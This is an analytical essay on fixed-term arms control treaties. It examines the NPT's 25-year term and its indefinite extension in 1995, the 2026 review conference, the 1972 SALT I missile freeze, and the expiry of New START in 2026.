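Graham made a good case that the conference had no power to abolish the treaty immediately. His claim about deadlock is weaker, because Article X.2 does not specify what happens if no option wins a majority. The phrase "continue in force" suggests that the treaty would carry on anyway, but "extended" suggests that it would otherwise expire. An earlier commentator, George Fischer, had read the negotiations as allowing a majority to end the treaty after 25 years. Graham replied that this was consistent with his own view if the majority did so by choosing a later end date, which is a strained reading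 of Fischer. Bunn was the first person to hold Graham's post and had worked on the treaty, yet he wrote in 1994 that the bargain "would be lost" if the parties did not extend it.

The dispute mattered because it determined who would gain from a deadlock. If Graham was right, the limits would survive a deadlock, and a state that wanted to end them would need a majority. If he was wrong, critics could end the limits just by preventing a majority. The uncertainty also helped anyone seeking concessions, since the nuclear powers could not be sure that a deadlock would be harmless.

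### Time to learn, or leverage

Koremenos's theory is that states choose a limited term when they do not yet know who will gain from an agreement, and this fits much of what the objectors said. In her NPT case study, she sorts their doubts into security, economic and political ones. For example, nobody knew how many states would join, or whether inspectors could separate civil from military uses of nuclear energy without holding back civil industry.

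The risks were also unequal. At worst, she argues, the nuclear powers would find that their weapons were a useless waste of resources. A non-nuclear state could lose much more if it gave up the bomb and others kept or acquired it. That would explain why the nuclear powers wanted a permanent treaty and many other states wanted a trial period. The trial had to be long because so much else affected a country's growth and security that the treaty's effects would be hard to separate out.

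The parties learned a good deal once the treaty was in force. They held reviews every five years, and in 1980 they were still too divided over civil technology and arms control to agree on a final document. By 1985, according to an American official, virtually all US exports of enriched uranium went to NPT parties. The nuclear powers had promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, but by the mid-1970s they had found that there would be none. France and Germany became alternative suppliers of nuclear technology, and European integration went ahead. Koremenos reports that essentially every party came to the 1995 conference in favour of some extension.

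She acknowledges that one case cannot test the link between uncertainty and limited terms. The NPT also fits her theory poorly in one respect. In her model, the parties divide the gains again when the first term ends, as the coffee exporters did when they revised their quotas, but the NPT conference could change only how long the treaty lasted. A state that had learned its share was bad would have needed an amendment to improve it, and any nuclear-weapon state could block an amendment.

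Koremenos's model deals with uncertainty that the parties can resolve once, but experience could not settle every doubt. After 25 years of American protection, West Germany still would not know whether it could count on a twenty-sixth. West Germany and Italy seem to have wanted a limited term at least as much to keep the nuclear option open as to study the treaty. Graham thought the objectors wanted to be able to arm if circumstances compelled them to, without having to invoke their supreme interests. By 1995 the European allies had dropped their opposition, which Onderco attributes partly to American conventional military assistance, credible nuclear protection and a growing distaste for nuclear weapons. These reasons have more to do with conditions outside the treaty than with how its benefits had turned out.

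The evidence for the leverage explanation is also good. Switzerland explicitly linked a limited term to progress on disarmament, and the American background paper had predicted the complaint. Bunn wrote that in 1995 the non-nuclear states would have "real bargaining leverage" for the first time since they had joined, which they could use to seek an end to nuclear testing, deeper cuts in arsenals and better security guarantees. If Graham was right about conditions, they could not attach these demands to the extension, but they could still bargain with their votes.

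Learning and leverage are hard to tell apart during the first term, because a state has to see how far the nuclear powers have disarmed before it knows what to demand. Koremenos suggests in a note that non-nuclear states might make their support for extension depend on the arms reductions they observe. The motives differ more clearly at the end of the term, when a state that has learned that the treaty serves it well can accept permanence, but one that values its leverage has reason to ask for another limited term even if it is satisfied so far.

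### Who stayed out

The limited term may have made the NPT acceptable to some states, but several of the treaty's sharpest critics still stayed out for decades. Tanzania did not join until 1991 and Brazil until 1998, and India never has. Argentina, Chile, South Africa, Algeria and Cuba also waited for decades, as did France and China, although the treaty let those two keep their weapons. The European Leadership Network's *When the cornerstone cracks* lists India, Pakistan and Israel as the notable states still outside the treaty.

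Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, compared when up to 157 countries ratified the NPT. In a given year, a country that had not yet joined was 41 percent less likely to do so if it was in a long-running rivalry with another state, and 71 percent more likely if it had a defence guarantee from a superpower. The second figure excludes the Latin American members of the Rio Pact, which tended to join later. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford a weapons programme, also tended to join later.

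Verdier did not test the effect of the 25-year term, which was the same for every country and so cannot explain why some joined before others. His results suggest that governments cared a great deal about their rivals and protectors. He also found that countries joined at about half the normal rate between 1977 and 1991, which he attributes to a breakdown in cooperation among nuclear suppliers and to weak inspections. Libya, Iran, Iraq and North Korea, all parties to the treaty, began violating it in those years. This was well before the term ended in 1995, so their programmes are poor evidence that states were preparing for a lawful end to the limits.

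Countries kept joining after the parties made the treaty permanent in 1995. Brazil joined in 1998 and Cuba in 2002. Both had stayed out for the whole 25-year term, so the prospect of an end date had not been enough to outweigh their other objections.

The best evidence that the 25-year term won over reluctant states is that Italy, West Germany and Switzerland joined the treaty after objecting to an unlimited one and asking for a fixed term. Italy and West Germany ratified in 1975 and Switzerland in 1977. But Italy and West Germany also had American protection and military assistance, and they ratified five years after the treaty entered into force. The limited term probably made it easier for them to accept the text in 1968, but it is much harder to show that they would have stayed out without it.

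## The 1995 decision to make the NPT permanent, and what followed

The conference that Article X.2 called for opened at UN headquarters in New York on 17 April 1995. On 11 May, the parties made the treaty permanent without a vote. States that had wanted another limited term got a set of disarmament goals, a stronger review process and a resolution on the Middle East. Much of this has produced no lasting results, and diplomats who were there still disagree about whether a new end date would have achieved more.

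### Ninety votes

The treaty had 178 parties by then, so any option needed 90 votes to pass. Rauf and Johnson reported in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (1995) that about 80 countries backed indefinite extension in the opening debate. Ten opposed it, seven of them Arab states, and another seven supported alternatives. The rest did not commit to a position.

Governments submitted three proposals by the 5 May deadline. Canada proposed extending the treaty indefinitely. Mexico proposed the same but added recommendations on how the parties should meet their obligations. Indonesia and ten other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, proposed extending the treaty for 25 years at a time, with automatic renewal unless a majority of the parties voted against it.

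To build a majority for indefinite extension, Canada picked out 74 countries to lobby before the conference. Of these, 28 were undecided, 19 leaned against and 27 leaned in favour. Canadian diplomats began collecting sponsors for their text on 19 April, had 65 by 1 May and reached 90 on 4 May. Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland were slow to sign because they feared that an early majority would cut short the separate talks on disarmament. By 11 May the Canadian text had 111 sponsors and the Indonesian one had 14, while Mexico had not looked for any.

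The Western governments had feared a much worse result. Barely half the parties attended a preparatory meeting in September 1994, as Onderco and Nuti noted in *Extending the NPT* (2020), a collection of participants' accounts. All the nuclear-weapon states except China had made indefinite extension a major aim of their foreign policy. After that meeting, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, ambassadors and trade representatives toured the world's capitals to argue for it. President Bill Clinton and Colin Powell, who had recently retired as America's top military officer, each wrote to Nelson Mandela, the president of South Africa. The White House also asked Mexico's leader to silence the diplomat heading the Mexican delegation, and Venezuela's leader to remove the diplomat heading the Venezuelan one.

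Rauf and Johnson thought some of this pressure was misplaced. Many governments had already decided that a lasting treaty served their own security, and the repeated approaches irritated them.

### Avoiding a ballot

The parties never settled whether a vote would be open or secret. In a secret ballot, a government could have sponsored the Canadian text to please Washington and then voted against it. After the decision, Malaysia's ambassador said he would have preferred a secret ballot and that the outcome would have been different, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995).

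The nuclear-weapon states were ready to call a vote if necessary, but a narrow win would have left a large minority publicly opposed to a treaty that any of them could leave on three months' notice. Opponents of indefinite extension expected to lose a vote and would have given up their chance of concessions by forcing one. Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, the conference president, favoured a rolling 25-year extension but was determined to get a decision without a vote. According to the Acronym Institute, his soundings showed that a majority supported indefinite extension and that most of that majority also wanted much more on disarmament.

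Canada's majority might not have held. Du Preez (2026), in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, recalled that many delegates had signed without instructions from their capitals. He cited a survey of speeches that found only 63 to 73 delegations in favour of unconditional indefinite extension. He also wrote that the list of sponsors was not public, whereas Rauf and Johnson reported that delegates heard it read out in a plenary session on 5 May. Neither account is neutral, since du Preez served on the South African delegation and Rauf on the Canadian one. Canada could have lost 21 of its 111 sponsors and kept its majority, so indefinite extension would probably have won an open ballot, but the result of a secret ballot is harder to predict.

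### South Africa changes its mind

South Africa had built a small nuclear arsenal, dismantled it and joined the treaty in 1991. In January 1995 Peter Goosen, its foreign ministry's main official on nuclear matters, presented a legal analysis of the ways to extend the treaty. One option was a series of fixed periods, and the parties would have to vote for each new one. Under Indonesia's later proposal, the treaty would continue unless they voted to stop it.

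Du Preez, who worked with Goosen, wrote a memorandum in February recommending this option, with periods of 15 years. The treaty could then last forever, but the non-nuclear states would have a regular opportunity to press the nuclear powers on disarmament. He also advised keeping the position quiet for a while, so that South Africa could mediate between the two camps. The foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, never formally approved it.

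Thabo Mbeki, the deputy president, settled South Africa's position at a meeting in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April. Nzo preferred a limited extension, and his adviser Abdul Minty argued for a single fixed period. To the officials' surprise, Mbeki insisted that the treaty was too important to put at risk. He compared freedom from the threat of nuclear annihilation to a basic human right, and concluded that the country had to support indefinite extension without conditions. He proposed accompanying the extension with principles that would have moral weight but could not endanger the treaty if states ignored them. Goosen and du Preez drafted them overnight.

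Du Preez found no evidence that American pressure influenced Mbeki's decision, though a common theory is that it came out of meetings with Clinton and the US vice president, Al Gore, a few weeks earlier. Participants also dispute who thought of the principles. At the 2018 meeting that Onderco and Nuti recorded, the Canadian diplomat Sven Jurschewsky traced them to conversations with Goosen that began at a pool table in an English manor house. Minty replied that no diplomat had been authorised to hold such talks, and that the idea came from a debate he had led inside South Africa.

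Nzo announced the policy to the conference on 19 April. He rejected both a fixed period and a conditional extension, and offered the principles as a "yardstick" for judging the parties' progress. Dhanapala asked the South Africans for a draft, which about 25 delegations then negotiated in private, and most of the others had no say in the wording. The Non-Aligned Movement met in Bandung, Indonesia, the following week and failed to agree on a common position, partly because South Africa would not drop its support for indefinite extension. This left the movement's members, who made up more than half the parties to the treaty, free to make their own choice.

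### What the parties adopted on 11 May

The package consisted of three decisions and a resolution. *Strengthening the review process* kept the conferences held every five years. It also required their preparatory meetings, which had mostly dealt with procedure, to discuss how to carry out the treaty. Conferences were to set goals for the next five years as well as examine the last five. Canada's slogan for the arrangement was "permanence with accountability".

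*Principles and Objectives* was the decision that grew out of the South African draft. It called for

- a treaty banning all nuclear tests, to be finished no later than 1996;
- an immediate start to negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs) for weapons;
- "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear-weapon states to reduce their arsenals, with elimination as the ultimate goal.

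It also covered inspections, civil nuclear energy, nuclear-weapon-free zones, protection against nuclear attack and the need to bring every country into the treaty. Only the test ban had a deadline. The nuclear-weapon states could accept the list because it set no timetable for disarmament.

The indefinite extension relied on careful wording. *The NPT in 1995* (2020), by Kimball and Rydell, explains that the decision stated that the treaty would continue indefinitely because a majority supported this, so a government could let the text pass without saying that it belonged to the majority. The preamble mentioned the other two decisions, but the nuclear powers made sure that extension did not depend on them. Iran still called the result a "conditional indefinite extension". Rauf and Johnson disagreed, because only the extension was legally binding under Article X.2 and a failure to keep the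 other promises could not undo it.

*The resolution on the Middle East* was the concession that secured Arab acquiescence to the permanent extension. On 9 May, 14 Arab states circulated a text that singled out Israel, which was outside the treaty and had nuclear facilities that the IAEA did not inspect. The United States refused to accept any mention of Israel by name. Egypt knew it could not stop the extension, but it could call for a vote, which by then almost everybody wanted to avoid. The compromise called on all states in the region to join the treaty and endorsed a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. It did not name Israel, so Egypt declined to sponsor it, and the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored it instead.

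Iran then objected to the resolution's praise for the Middle East peace process, and held up the final meeting for almost two hours. Dhanapala opened it just after noon, and the conference adopted all three decisions within minutes, followed by the resolution. Syria said afterwards that it could not agree to either the extension or the resolution unless Israel joined the treaty.

### What an end date was worth

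Opponents of permanence said the treaty's expiry was the only real leverage the non-nuclear states had over the nuclear powers. Nigeria told the conference that indefinite extension removed the urgency from disarmament talks. Malaysia called such an extension a "carte blanche" for the nuclear-weapon states. Supporters replied, as they had in the 1960s, that states would prepare to arm as an end date approached. Robert Einhorn, a former American official, argued in the PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025) that permanence gave countries less reason to acquire enrichment plants or other technology as a hedge against expiry.

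The strength of both arguments depends on the type of extension, especially on what happens if the parties cannot agree when a period ends.

| Type of extension | If no majority forms when a period ends |
|---|---|
| Indefinite | No period ends, so the treaty continues |
| 25-year periods with automatic renewal (Indonesia's text) | The treaty continues |
| Fixed periods, each needing a vote (South Africa's earlier option) | The treaty ends |
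| One fixed period | The treaty ends, even if most parties want to keep it |

Indonesia's text would have given the critics little leverage, since they would have needed a majority to end the treaty. Malaysia's ambassador, who supported this text, acknowledged that it would have amounted to indefinite extension, though with a legal basis for reviewing what the nuclear powers had done. South Africa's earlier option would have given the critics much more leverage, because the nuclear powers would have had to win a majority every 15 years. Its legal basis was also weaker, at least if Bunn was right that the treaty meant successive periods to follow one another automatically.

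Even under that option, the non-nuclear states would have been threatening to end a treaty that protected them. Nabil Fahmy, who advised Egypt's foreign minister in 1995 and later became foreign minister, told the PIR Center that indefinite extension was a big mistake. He also said that no party wanted to end the treaty. That weakens his case, because the nuclear powers could presumably see this too. The non-nuclear states might still have bargained over the length of the next term, because a five-year renewal would have been embarrassing but not disastrous.

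The treaty's first 25 years offer little support for the leverage argument. According to figures Malaysia gave the conference, the two largest arsenals held 38,700 warheads in 1970 and 40,000 in 1995, while the arsenals of the other three nuclear-weapon states grew from 400 to almost 1,200. The approaching extension decision had not produced disarmament, although the superpowers had begun deep cuts by the early 1990s for other reasons.

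Events during the conference are better evidence for the opponents. By November 1994, American officials had concluded that an indefinite extension would require concessions. They were even prepared to consider a legally binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members, but they never had to offer it. The day after the extension, the parties were still trying to agree on a final declaration about how well the treaty was working. Rauf and Johnson reported that Britain and France, apparently content with what they had won, were reluctant to compromise over disarmament. Some non-aligned countries felt they had already given up too much, and the conference ended without a declaration. France and China were both testing nuclear weapons within months.

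### What the parties delivered

Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, on schedule. It has never entered into force, because nine of the countries that must ratify it have not done so or, in Russia's case, have withdrawn their ratification. Fahmy said that Egypt refused to ratify the test-ban treaty because making the NPT permanent had fixed an unequal arrangement in the Middle East, with Israel free of the obligations its neighbours had accepted.

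The talks on fissile material have produced no treaty. Diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on a mandate for negotiations shortly before the 1995 NPT conference. But the Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, and its members include India, Pakistan and Israel, which have nuclear weapons and do not belong to the NPT.

By Malaysia's figures, the five nuclear-weapon states had about 41,000 warheads in 1995. The world total is now roughly 12,000, about 70 percent lower, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement and the arsenals of the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty. Most of the drop came from American and Russian cuts after the Cold War, and the two countries had signed major reduction treaties before the 1995 conference met. The promises made at the conference may have helped sustain the cuts, but it would be hard to show that they caused them.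 The trend is also turning, as Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) described. China is building up its arsenal faster, France has announced an expansion, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces expired in February 2026.

The Middle East resolution has fared worst. Israel has not joined the treaty, and the zone has not been created. In 2010 the parties agreed to hold a regional conference in 2012 on creating it, but the conference never took place.

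The strengthened reviews have produced two sets of further promises and a series of failures.

| Review conference | Result |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Agreement on 13 practical steps, with an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals |
| 2005 | No agreement |
| 2010 | Agreement on 22 disarmament actions |
| 2015 | The United States blocks agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone |
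| 2022 | Russia blocks agreement over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it occupies at Zaporizhzhia |
| 2026 | No agreement, mainly because of a dispute over Iran |

The agreement of 2000 followed pressure from the New Agenda Coalition, a group of middle powers that South Africa had helped to found. Du Preez also credited the American delegation, which looked for disarmament goals that both sides could accept. The agreement is some evidence that non-nuclear states kept some influence after the treaty became permanent. But the promises did not last. For example, one of the 13 steps was to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

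Some non-nuclear states have looked for other leverage. Einhorn noted that several would accept stricter IAEA inspections only if there was more progress towards disarmament. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every party and so creates no privileged group. Einhorn attributed the growing interest in this approach to the nuclear powers' perceived failure to keep their commitments. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

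### The 2026 Review Conference

Diplomats from 130 states met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, two months after the United States and Israel began a second round of attacks on Iran. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote several drafts of an outcome document but did not submit the last one for adoption because he saw there was no consensus.

The main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, according to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected it and objected that the conference president had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its IAEA-inspected nuclear facilities. Goodman pointed out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that the 2015 and 2022 conferences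 had also each broken down over a single regional issue, and argued that these meetings should not focus on such issues.

Even with a deal on Iran, the document would have been weak. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about each other's arsenals but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Chatham House reported that they struck out demands to begin negotiations and even a request to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft called for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control. The non-nuclear states did defeat an American attempt to remove support for the test-ban treaty.

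One of the deletions concerned a central part of the 1995 bargain. The first draft had stated that indefinite extension of the treaty did not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, but the final version omitted this line, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Dhanapala had given much the same assurance in 1995, and China had told the conference that the extension should not be read as perpetuating the nuclear powers' privileges.

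The failure had no legal effect, and all parties remain bound by their obligations. The next conference is due in 2031. The American delegate questioned whether the review process was still relevant. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, warned the nuclear-weapon states not to assume that other states would keep meeting their obligations if the nuclear-weapon states neglected their own.

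### If the treaty had come up for renewal in 2020

If the NPT had been extended for only 25 years in 1995, the term would have run out in 2020. Adlan Margoev, a Russian researcher, told the PIR Center he doubted that Western delegates would have pushed for language they knew Moscow would reject if the treaty's survival had been at stake. He also thought the nuclear powers might have been more committed to arms control between conferences. The events of 1995 lend his view some support, since the United States accepted a deadline for the test ban and considered going further on security guarantees when it needed votes. With another decision due in 2020, the nuclear powers would have risked more by neglecting the promises of 2000 and 2010.

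Jeffrey Knopf, an American political scientist, reached the opposite conclusion in the same collection. He did not believe the parties would have renewed the treaty in the 2020 review cycle, and thought the world might now have no non-proliferation treaty. Governments would have had little hope of negotiating a replacement. The danger would have begun well before the deadline, because throughout the 2010s Iran's neighbours would have had to plan for a date after which Iran might be legally free to build a bomb, and Iran would have had to consider their plans.

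Knopf's forecast seems too gloomy, because an extension needs only a majority, while review conferences need consensus. Russia was able to block the 2022 outcome document on its own, but it could not have blocked an extension that way. Margoev made a similar mistake about the non-nuclear states when he imagined the nuclear powers needing the consent of every one of them. An extension would have needed the support of only 96 of the 191 parties.

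That would not have been a formality. Absent states count against every option, and 96 votes would have been almost three-quarters of the states that took part in 2026. Attendance would surely have been higher with the treaty's future at stake, as it was in 1995. The pandemic also delayed the 2020 conference until 2022, so a treaty that needed a positive vote would have reached its end date before the parties could meet. They would probably have improvised a short extension, on doubtful legal authority.

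Du Preez, who had once recommended such a vote, now thinks that agreement on another term might have been impossible in 2022. Indonesia's text would not have required agreement, since the treaty would have renewed automatically. The nuclear powers would then have had little to fear from the decision, and there is little reason to think they would have disarmed any faster. A term that needed a positive vote to renew might have won more from them around 2020, perhaps a firmer commitment to the test ban or binding security guarantees. It is much less likely that it would have persuaded the United States, Russia or China to give up weapons they thought they needed against each other. For those smaller gains, the non-nuclear states would have had to risk losing the treaty that restrained their neighbours.

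## The five-year missile freeze of 1972 and the expiry of New START in 2026

In May 1972, two years after the NPT took effect, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles. The Interim Agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze missile launchers for five years and let the Soviet Union keep more of them than the United States. In 1974 the two governments agreed on equal ceilings for a longer-lasting treaty. The freeze expired in October 1977 before they had finished that treaty, so they kept observing the old limits. New START, a much later treaty, had equal limits from the beginning. It expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the United States never formally answered a Russian offer to keep to its limits.

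### Unequal ceilings

The freeze covered submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in fixed launchers, mostly underground silos. Neither side could start building new ICBM silos after 1 July 1972. Each could add submarine launchers up to a ceiling, but only if it dismantled the same number of older launchers. The submarine figures below come from the treaty text in NTI's *SALT I*, and the ICBM figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

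| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers in 1972, including those under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |
| All missile launchers | 1,710 | about 2,360 |

Washington accepted a lower missile ceiling than Moscow's partly because it could not have built many more missiles by 1977 anyway. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes, the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had more than 1,000 submarine missiles within five years. The next American submarine would not be ready before 1978 or 1979, even if work sped up as much as possible. The freeze therefore interrupted far more Soviet construction than American.

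The United States was also ahead in weapons that the agreement left out. It had about 550 heavy bombers, 110 of them in storage, while the Soviet Union had 140. The United States was fitting its missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. In early 1973 the Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, told President Richard Nixon that SALT I had traded a Soviet advantage in quantity for an American one in quality, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*.

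The Soviet government thought it was the one at a disadvantage. Its negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, pointed out that America's NATO allies also had missile submarines and that American submarines could use bases abroad. He said the higher Soviet ceiling "only partially compensates" for this. The Americans rejected the argument, but it shows how hard it was to say which side had the tighter limit.

The agreement had a withdrawal clause with six months' notice, and it would end early if the two sides concluded a fuller treaty. Under another clause, the freeze would not prejudice the terms of later limits. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, warned that if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years, the United States might have grounds to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. That treaty, concluded together with the freeze, restricted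 missile defences and had no end date. Kissinger believed that Moscow had agreed to SALT I only because of the American missile defence programme. If he was right, the Soviet Union risked losing a treaty it valued by letting the freeze expire without a replacement.

### The Jackson amendment

Only two senators voted against the SALT I agreements. The most effective critic was Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, who thought the Soviet lead in land-based missiles mattered more than the American lead in bombers and submarines. He proposed an amendment about the treaty that would follow the freeze, rather than trying to defeat the freeze itself. It asked the president to seek terms that would not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The Senate passed the amendment 56 to 35 in September 1972.

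Jackson argued that the American lead in technology could not last, and that in a permanent treaty it could not make up for having fewer missiles. "You cannot freeze technology," he said, in an editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). His amendment was only a request, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. *The Aftermath of SALT*, a critical article from the time, observed that there were enough votes to block a permanent agreement as unfavourable as the interim one.

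The amendment left open what counted as equality. Jackson spoke at different times of equal numbers of missiles, equal launchers adjusted for the weight they could carry, and a balance that included bombers. In *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Michael Krepon thought the breadth was deliberate, because it won an easy majority and made Jackson the judge of whether a later treaty met the standard.

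Congress thus accepted for five years an inequality that it would probably have refused to make permanent, as the theory of end dates predicts. The United States then sought equal numbers, but not only because of Jackson. Kissinger told Nixon in early 1973 that the next agreement could not leave serious inequalities, because other countries would conclude that the United States was inferior. Nixon doubted that the country would ever build up to the Soviet level of about 2,500 missiles and bombers. He called the right to do so theoretical, since the Senate was unwilling to pay for it.

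### Why the next treaty needed a longer term

In July 1974 the two sides discussed extending the freeze by two or three years. The Soviet Union would keep its extra launchers and the United States would be allowed more missiles with MIRVs. Kissinger, by then also secretary of state, explained in the White House's *Press Conference of Henry A. Kissinger* (1974) why they dropped the idea. The extension would have lapsed around 1979. The Americans planned to deploy the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber after that date, and the Soviet MIRV programme would have been reaching full size at about the same time. Each side would therefore have spent the whole extension preparing for "the break-out period" that followed.

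The negotiators responded with a treaty that would last until the end of 1985. This moved the expiry date away from the time when each side would be most worried about the other's new weapons, but it made the unequal numbers much harder to defend. Kissinger said either side might bear an inequality for five years, but that adding ten more made it unacceptable.

At a summit in Vladivostok that November, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed that each side could have up to 2,400 missiles and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Moscow dropped its demand for compensation for American aircraft based near Soviet territory. Kissinger thought the burden was roughly even, because the ceiling on totals would constrain Soviet plans more and the ceiling on MIRVs would constrain American plans more. Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* records that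 the existing freeze would stay in force until October 1977.

The end date was one of several influences on this outcome, along with the Senate, the new American weapons and the threat to the ABM Treaty. But under a permanent freeze, the United States would have had to ask the Soviet Union to give up an advantage guaranteed by treaty. The five-year agreement gave the Soviet Union no legal claim to its higher numbers after 1977.

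### More warheads on the same launchers

The freeze limited launchers, so either side could expand its arsenal by putting more warheads on each missile. The agreement expressly allowed them to modernise and replace missiles. A table from the Federation of American Scientists, based on the Defense Department's annual reports, gives these totals for strategic warheads:

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
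|---|---|---|
| End of 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 |
| 30 September 1977 | 8,400 | 3,300 |
| 1 January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

Between mid-1972 and the last days of the freeze, the American warhead total grew by 47 percent and the Soviet total by 32 percent. These are rough, unclassified estimates. The same series shows the United States gaining 600 warheads in the last three months of 1977, though part of that increase may reflect a change in how the Pentagon counted.

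The United States was already adding warheads quickly before 1972, so the freeze did not start this growth. By ruling out new silos, the freeze may have made it more attractive to put more warheads on each missile. But both governments also wanted MIRVs because a single missile could then hit more targets and, if its warheads were accurate, destroy several enemy silos.

The Americans had kept MIRVs out of the limits to protect their own lead. In early 1973 Kissinger still thought Nixon had been wise to reject a limit four years earlier, when the American programme was just beginning. But he warned that the United States had perhaps a year and a half to control the Soviet programme, because nobody could verify a ban once testing began. Soviet ICBMs could lift about four times as much weight as American ones, so they could carry many more warheads once Soviet engineers mastered the technology.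 In September 1977 President Jimmy Carter told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the Soviet Union was putting MIRVs on its heavy SS-18 missiles at an unexpected and troubling speed, according to the *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977).

The number of Soviet warheads more than doubled in just over three years after the freeze ended. Podvig (2008) explained in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the added warheads came from MIRVs, which the 1972 agreement had not constrained. The Soviet Union could have added just as many if the freeze had stayed in force, so the increase is not an example of the burst of building that critics of end dates predict when a restriction expires.

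Some work during the freeze prepared for what came later. American engineers developed Trident and the B-1, and by early 1973 the Soviet Union was testing three new ICBMs, two of them for the first time since the agreement. Nixon told his military advisers not to slow necessary tests "just to show good faith on SALT". All of this was legal, and most of it would have made sense even without an end date, because both countries needed to replace ageing weapons.

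### October 1977

The freeze was due to expire on 3 October 1977, and the new treaty was still unfinished. On 23 September the United States announced that it would do nothing inconsistent with the limits while talks continued, as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. The Soviet government made a matching statement two days later. These were separate statements of intent, so neither country had to ratify anything.

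Carter met Gromyko in Washington on the day of the American announcement and told him he thought they were very close to a treaty. One of the main outstanding numbers was the limit on missiles with MIRVs. When they met again a few days later, Carter wanted 1,200 and Gromyko offered 1,250, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Gromyko also offered to cut the overall ceiling from 2,400 to 2,250 after 1980. Breaking the old limits in October would have put at risk a treaty that both governments wanted and could expect to finish.

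Carter and Brezhnev signed that treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. The United States never ratified it, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, each government still promised to observe the treaty's limits if the other did, and the United States kept to them until 1986. The two countries thus accepted limits on their launchers for almost nine years without a treaty in force that required them.

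An end date can therefore pass without a race if both sides want a successor. In this case both sides also gave up fairly little by showing restraint. Kissinger had noted in 1973 that forces were moving towards fewer, more complex weapons, and MIRVs let both countries grow stronger without new silos. Compliance was also easy to check, because the 1972 limits relied on satellites and other national means of observation, which kept working after the agreement ended. Mutual promises would have been harder to keep up if the limits had really held back something both militaries wanted, or had depended on foreign inspectors.

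### New START runs out

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Its predecessor, START I, had expired in December 2009 while New START was still under negotiation. Lewis (2026) recalled in *The 700 Club* that the White House proposed a short political pledge not to build beyond the old limits. Moscow refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could admit foreign inspectors. The gap did little harm because the two presidents signed New START four months later.

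New START took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five years. They extended it for the full five years in February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed. Keeping binding limits beyond 5 February 2026 would have required a new agreement.

The system of checks broke down well before then. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would stay within the numerical limits. The last counts the two countries exchanged date from September 2022, when the United States declared 1,420 deployed warheads on 659 missiles and bombers, and Russia declared 1,549 on 540.

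In September 2025 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, offered to observe the central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. His offer resembled the 1977 arrangement. President Donald Trump told reporters that it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally answered, and Lewis thought the silence offended Moscow more than a plain refusal would have. When the treaty expired, Trump called for a new and better one. The American government wanted an agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026).

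China was not a party to New START, and its arsenal was growing quickly. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that China had more than 600 warheads, and Lewis expected it to pass 1,000 by 2030. Washington could therefore see equal limits with Russia as a disadvantage, because they capped the US arsenal while China caught up. American planners had to consider how to deter both Russia and China under a ceiling negotiated only with Russia.

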